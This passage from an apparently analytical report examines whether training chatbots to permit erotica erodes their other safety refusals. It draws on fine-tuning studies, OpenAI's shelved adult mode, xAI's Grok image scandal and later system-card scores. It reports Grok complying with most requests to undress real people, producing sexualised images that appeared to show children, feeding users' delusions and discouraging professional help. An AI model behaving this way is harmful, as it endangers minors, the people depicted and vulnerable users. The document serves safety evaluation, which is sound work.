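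The spread of three runs, from lowest to highest, is on average about 1.7 times their standard deviation. A typical spread of 5 points therefore corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3 points, and the largest spread to about 15. Combining the typical standard deviation with the sampling error widens the margin of error on Mistral's 30-point drop from 10.5 points to 12. Using the largest would widen it to about 32 points, more than the drop itself, and a single run couldn't show whether this kind of training reliably weakens safety refusals.

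The same model can also respond differently to the same prompt when asked again. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four models under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, a setting that controls how varied the replies are. For between 18% and 28% of the prompts, the verdict varied across trials, such as a refusal in one and an answer in another. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single trial agreed with the overall verdict 98.7% of the time at the lowest temperature and 90.3% at the highest.

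Chen and colleagues repeated their over-refusal experiments with five random seeds, using the same five for every method. To estimate the uncertainty from variation between runs and between prompts, they repeatedly drew random samples of the runs and of the prompts within each run. They did this only for answers to harmless requests, and didn't test whether the differences in safety scores were larger than chance would produce. A developer who lifts a category would need to do this analysis for both harmless requests and safety scores.

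### Refusals and harm

Even a precise refusal rate can mislead, because the damage a model may do after losing some refusals also depends on how useful its answers are. Fraser and colleagues asked two fine-tuned models for insults to use on a relative with different political views. Llama gave a vague complaint about the economy, and Mistral gave a list of crude abuse. Both count as answers, but on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, Llama's scored 0.04 and Mistral's scored 0.90.

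Harm scores can be misleading. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained a Qwen model on multiple-choice questions, it began to answer unsafe requests with single letters. An automatic judge rated many of these replies as harmful, even though they contained no useful information. The choice of test can also reverse a conclusion. After training on arithmetic, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model became safer on one set of unsafe prompts and less safe on another.

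It makes sense to measure both and have people read some of the replies. For erotica, the harm score would have to follow the developer's new policy to avoid the kind of bias the judge showed in the swearing experiment.

### What each view predicts

A shared final step with partly separate detectors, like the toy model described earlier, fits the effects of lifting safety and cybersecurity better than a single mechanism behind all refusals. If there were only one mechanism, lifting any category should weaken all the others. The effects of lifting safety fit that prediction well, and so does the finding that harmless training weakens a late step common to many refusals. But when cybersecurity was lifted, Mistral lost 61 points on cybersecurity and almost nothing on bias, toxicity or privacy.

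If the view that developers can set categories separately is right, spillover should shrink when the training includes examples of what should stay the same. It did in both Amazon models and, much more convincingly, in Tan and colleagues' experiments. Zhang and colleagues' models, which learned to follow written safety policies, also kept their ordinary refusals. Mistral's bias score did not fully recover, which is evidence against a strong version of this view, but fine-tuning with retain data kept the score at 96%, so the training method may be the cause.

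A change of persona may add to the loss of other refusals, as it seemed to when models learned to play film villains, but it can't be the only cause. On the persona view, spillover depends on what sort of character would give the training answers. Someone who cheerfully explains how to build a bomb seems more likely to be prejudiced than someone who helps with suspicious code, and Mistral's bias scores fit that rather well. But the main Amazon method never showed the model a harmful answer, so the model had no bad character to imitate. Training on customer support messages or general instructions also weakens refusals without suggesting a bad character. SaRFT protected refusals during role-play, which shows that much of the loss is avoidable.

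If the hard part is drawing the line within sexual content, a model should make mistakes close to that line even when its other refusals are intact. Nothing in particular follows about malware. None of these experiments lifted part of a category and tested the rest, although the paired examples about politics show that a model can learn such a line imperfectly. The closest evidence is from chemistry and biology, where lifting refusals in one field weakened those in the other by 9 to 18 points and left those in cybersecurity almost unchanged. If the same holds for erotica, the refusals most at risk are those for sexual content that the developer still forbids, and a test that treats sexual content as a single category would miss the loss.

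## What happened when OpenAI and xAI tried to allow explicit content

Two companies have tried to allow explicit content in chatbots with millions of users. OpenAI planned an adult mode for ChatGPT but shelved it before release. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, loosened the rules for its chatbot Grok and released the result. Most public information about either attempt comes from journalists citing unnamed sources, and neither company has published refusal rates by category from before and after its attempt.

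### OpenAI's adult mode

OpenAI's written rules had left room for erotica since February 2025. That October, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company planned to offer it to verified adults in ChatGPT in December. Altman wrote on X that the company was confident it could keep minors out and wanted to "treat adult users like adults", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). 404 Media quotes him comparing the plan to the limits society sets with R-rated films.

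There was a commercial case too. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* notes that the announcement came amid reports that people were spending less time on ChatGPT. Fortune cites an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that adult-focused AI platforms had taken 14.5% of a market that OnlyFans used to dominate, up from 1.5% a year earlier.

OpenAI missed the December date, moved the release to the first quarter of 2026, and postponed it again in early March because other work was "a higher priority for more users". Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that the feature would let ChatGPT write explicit text but not produce explicit images, audio or video. A spokesperson described the result as smut rather than pornography, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

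On 26 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the project indefinitely. OpenAI confirmed this and told the newspaper that it wanted long-term research on the effects of explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding on a product (The Star, *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot*, 2026).

The project still had no launch date in September 2026, though OpenAI had not formally cancelled it, according to the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). ChatGPT was still restricting explicit requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) from August, describes an extra filter outside the model that is meant to stop graphic erotic content from reaching users. The filter evidently applies to adults too, because the card lists further restrictions for users who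 may be under 18.

### The reported training trouble

OpenAI's engineers reportedly found it harder than expected to get models that had learned to avoid sexual content to produce it reliably. Models trained on data that included sexual content also wrote about illegal acts, including incest and bestiality, and the engineers had difficulty filtering this out. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* attributes this account to the Financial Times, which cited two people familiar with the matter.

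The first of these problems is surprising because refusals are usually easy to remove. Cao and colleagues weakened them with harmless training data alone, and OpenAI, which has far more resources, could probably get its models to stop refusing.

The difficulty was probably getting the models to write explicit content reliably. A model that writes a scene on the first attempt, refuses on the second and skips the explicit part on the third has lost most of its refusals, but it would make a poor product. Papers on refusals rarely test for this, since they usually count a request as answered however poor the answer is.

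OpenAI also had to keep the rest of the model's behavior the same. When a company uses retain data to protect a model's other refusals, the refusal it wants to remove should weaken much more slowly, as it did in the toy model with separate detectors.

Another possibility is that the models were trained on too little erotica to write it well. In its August card, OpenAI describes using classifiers to reduce harmful or sensitive material in its training data. The card's example is sexual content involving minors, so it is unclear how much lawful erotica the classifiers also remove. If they remove a lot, the engineers had to teach the models to write erotica and not just to stop refusing, which would probably take many more examples.

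Reports differ on the second problem. The Next Web describes it as a problem with what the models wrote after training, and Business Today (2026) as a problem with the datasets, from which OpenAI had to filter illegal or harmful material. Both outlets were summarising the same Financial Times article, so their accounts are not independent. The engineers may well have had both problems.

If the training stories included incest, the models reproduced what was in their training data, and better sorting would have helped. If the engineers had already removed those stories, training on permitted sexual content led the models to produce forbidden sexual content without examples of it, and cleaner data would not fully prevent that spillover. Both explanations support the view that the hard part is separating permitted from forbidden sexual content.

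Filtering out explicit content about incest would be difficult. A filter that blocked every mention of incest would also block discussion of Sophocles' *Oedipus Rex*. If an explicit story makes clear that two characters are related only in a single line near the beginning, a filter that reads short passages separately would miss it.

None of the reports mentions malware, weapons or any other non-sexual category. This is only weak evidence that spillover to those categories was small, because the journalists were writing about erotica and their sources may not have discussed anything else. OpenAI may have tested the other categories without publishing the results. The reports also don't describe any change in the models' character, so the case offers little support for the persona view.

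OpenAI seems to have found it hard to produce adult content under its own restrictions, at a scale where rare failures would be numerous and public. This doesn't show that chatbots can't write erotica. The Next Web points out that a number of smaller and less closely watched companies already sell AI-generated adult content.

### The other reasons for stopping

Other objections would have applied even if the model wrote only permitted erotica and kept every other refusal. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's council on wellbeing and AI, a group of eight researchers and experts, had unanimously warned against the feature. They expected some users to become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and thought minors would almost certainly gain access. One member, citing people who had taken their own lives after becoming attached to ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".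 The Next Web reported that by March the company faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths.

Some employees doubted that the feature fit OpenAI's mission. A former senior employee told the Financial Times, as quoted by Futurism, that AI should not replace friends or family.

Two people told the Financial Times that some investors had also asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* adds that the scandal over Grok's sexual images had alarmed investors. OpenAI was also dropping other consumer projects, and shut down its video app, Sora, the same week. Gus Hurwitz, a technology policy scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, told Axios that the retreat looked first of all like "a pure business decision", and that companies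 don't want to frighten potential investors with legal or political uncertainty. Axios also saw signs that OpenAI was preparing to go public.

OpenAI also had trouble telling adults from minors. It planned to estimate users' ages with software. The Financial Times reported an overall error rate of about 10%, and the Wall Street Journal reported that the system had at one point mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. OpenAI replied that its system performed in line with industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

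The 12% rate is the share of minors mistaken for adults, while the 10% rate covers errors among all users. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in March, according to Axios, and the Journal put the number of teenagers among them at around 100 million. If the system mistook 12% of those teenagers for adults, 12 million of them could have reached the erotica. A 10% error rate across all users would mean 90 million errors, so the other 78 million would be adults mistaken for minors, or nearly one adult in ten. The two rates may come from different versions of the system, so this is only a rough estimate. It suggests that most errors would have locked adults out, while the advisers were worried about the less common error of letting minors in.

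In the earlier example, the model made four checks before writing an explicit story and was assumed to recognise an adult user 97% of the time. With the Journal's figure instead, a minor's chance of getting an otherwise permitted story rises from about 3% to 11%. Better judgement about the story itself wouldn't lower that chance.

Outsiders can't tell which objection ended the project. OpenAI publicly cited only the need for research on the effects on users. The Next Web suggests that investors' doubts may have been decisive. The reports of training trouble are credible, since two people described it and it resembles what researchers would expect, but OpenAI could have solved it and still shelved the feature.

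### Grok's sexual features

xAI released its sexual features first and restricted some of them after a scandal. The fullest account is by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, an investigation that the Washington Post published in 2026. They interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and of X, Musk's social network, and obtained internal documents.

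xAI employs hundreds of people to label Grok's outputs so that engineers can improve the model. At first the company told several teams to skip sexual material, so that the labels wouldn't teach Grok to produce it. In spring 2025 it asked staff to sign a waiver acknowledging that they would have to work with sexual and disturbing content, and by that summer it had changed the rule. One person who worked on the image generator was told that it was fine to label AI-generated nudes. Another, who worked on audio recognition, said the team regularly trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations, some of which depicted sexual violence.

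This is the closest either case comes to training that could cause spillover, but there are too few details to tell whether it did. Training a system to recognise explicit speech doesn't necessarily teach it to reply in kind, although a manager said the purpose was to train Grok to engage in such conversations. Labels can also teach a model to refuse. If the staff marked sexual violence as unacceptable, the new rule might have helped Grok tell permitted content from forbidden, which it could not have learned from material that everyone skipped. The investigation doesn't describe how they marked it.

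Musk was meanwhile pressing for growth and favoured a measure called "user active seconds", which tracks how long people talk to the chatbot. In 2025 xAI released Ani, an anime-style companion with written instructions to be sexual, possessive and extremely jealous. Other companions also had instructions to hold the user's attention. The Post found Ani's traits specified in Grok's source code, so they aren't evidence that explicit training produces a worse character. A developer can produce such a character through written instructions, without changing the model's parameters.

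For most of 2025, xAI's safety team had only two or three people, compared with dozens at OpenAI and other rivals. The team's job included preventing major harms, such as people using Grok to build cyberweapons. If Grok turned out to refuse too few such requests, the team's small size could explain it at least as well as training on sexual content could.

### The image scandal

In December 2025 xAI built its image-editing tools into X, letting anyone with an account alter photographs of real people. Users had been asking Grok to undress women in photographs since at least June, when a post on X about this got more than 27 million views. In December such requests became a trend, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January. About 23,000 of them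 appeared to show children.

The total works out at about 11,400 images an hour. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) cites an earlier Bloomberg report of nearly 6,700 an hour. The two counts probably cover different periods and use different definitions of a sexualised image.

Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors generated by Grok, but the nonprofit's estimate covers sexualised images in general, not only naked ones. He also said that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal, and that "adversarial hacking" of its prompts might sometimes cause something unexpected. Authorities in California, Britain and the European Union opened investigations. xAI limited image generation to paying users, and in mid-January it restricted the editing of real people's photographs, but only in places where such images are illegal. Siddiqui and colleagues found that American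 users could still make such images in the Grok app.

The investigation's only figure resembling a refusal rate comes from the employee who worked on the image generator. They often saw requests to undress someone, starting in spring 2025, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. This is one person's impression, but if it holds for the spring, the labelling rule can't be the whole explanation, because Grok was already complying with most of these requests before the summer, by which time the rule had definitely changed.

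The new tool, which offered image editing to everyone on X, better explains the flood of images in December. Weak filters made it worse. X mostly found child sexual abuse material by matching uploads against a database of known illegal images, which would not include a newly edited photograph. Safety staff at X had repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could produce illegal images, and had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact.

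The scandal is therefore strong evidence that a permissive image editor is dangerous on a large social network, but weak evidence about spillover. It also involved images, while most of the experiments on refusals used text. A photo-editing model may share few parameters with a model that writes stories, and if so, training one would hardly change what the other refuses.

### Grok's failures outside sexual content

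If lifting refusals of sexual content weakens other refusals, Grok should also fail on unrelated subjects. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, found that it did. Between November 2025 and January 2026, its testers used Grok on the app, the website and X, with accounts for users aged 13 to 17 and without any sophisticated methods of getting round its safeguards.

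Grok missed signs of serious mental illness and sometimes built on users' delusions. It offered diagnoses, discouraged users from seeking professional help, and directed them to support only after the most explicit mentions of self-harm. It presented debunked conspiracy theories, such as a faked moon landing, as plausible. Even in Kids Mode, it produced biased replies, sexually violent language and detailed explanations of dangerous ideas.

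Spillover would produce this pattern, but the tests can't establish that it was the cause. They all took place after xAI changed its labelling rule, so there are no earlier results to compare them with. xAI also wanted Grok to be edgy from the start, and describes it as willing to answer "almost any question". Some of the conspiracy theories may have come from a "Conspiracy Mode" that xAI built. Grok might therefore have failed many of the same tests even without any training on sexual content.

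Poor replies about mental health also differ from lost refusals. A user who describes a delusion isn't asking for anything forbidden, and replying well takes judgement that a model may never have learned. Grok's explanations of dangerous ideas are more relevant to spillover, because a safety-trained model would normally decline to give them.

One of the findings is that xAI's boundary between erotic and non-erotic modes failed in ordinary use. xAI gave users who said they were under 18 a single companion, a red panda called Good Rudi. In long conversations, Good Rudi began to reply in the voices of the adult companions and gave teenagers access to erotic role-play. The app may have loaded the wrong companion, or the model may have stopped following its instructions as the conversation got longer. A developer who confines erotica to a marked mode would need to test the boundary in long conversations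 as well as short ones.

### Scores that change between versions

Refusals can also shift when a company hasn't announced a plan to lift any restrictions. OpenAI's August 2026 card gives scores for six versions of its chat models on difficult conversations from real use. Each score is the share of replies that did not break OpenAI's policy, measured without the extra filters that protect users. The table shows four of the eight categories.

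| Model | Sexual content | Sexual content involving minors | Violent wrongdoing | Hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.888 | 0.872 | 0.901 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.836 | 0.829 | 0.913 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.959 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June | 0.970 | 0.939 | 0.967 | 0.965 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 0.914 | 0.922 | 0.959 | 0.982 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 0.974 | 0.966 | 0.957 | 0.965 |

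The six models rank in the same order on both sexual categories, and the correlation between the two is 0.97. Violent wrongdoing and gore correlate next most closely with sexual content, at about 0.8, while hate has a correlation of about −0.5.

This fits the concern that refusals of forbidden sexual content are most at risk when a developer permits erotica. But it is only suggestive, because six closely related models are a small sample. OpenAI may also have worked on both categories at once, for instance before the May update, when both scores rose by more than 15 points. If that is why the scores rose together, relaxing refusals in one category wouldn't necessarily weaken them in the other.

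Scores within a category can also change a lot between versions. The share of replies that broke the policy on sexual content rose from 3% for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant to 8.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says Sol's performance is comparable except on sexual content and gore, and for sexual content it points to the extra filter.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the system card for an October update, reports a larger drop. On tests of sexual content for users under 18, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.904, down from 0.984 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Luna. The failure rate rose sixfold, from 1.6% to 9.6%. Luna's score is now close to the 0.888 that GPT-5.5 Instant scored before its May and June updates.

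Chance is unlikely to explain the 8-point drop. Even with only 100 prompts, the margin of error would be about 6 points by the formula used earlier for the Amazon study. Some of the drop could come from changes in the test, since OpenAI revises its datasets and graders over time. OpenAI also picks difficult cases for these tests and has other protections for users it believes are under 18, so the score doesn't mean that one in ten of teenagers' sexual requests gets a bad reply.

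The drop doesn't seem to reflect a looser policy across the whole generation of models either, because OpenAI describes the larger GPT-6 Astra as applying its limits for under-18s more consistently than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Something in the smaller model's training probably weakened this behaviour unintentionally. If OpenAI had launched its adult mode in the same update, many people would have taken Luna's lower score as proof of spillover.
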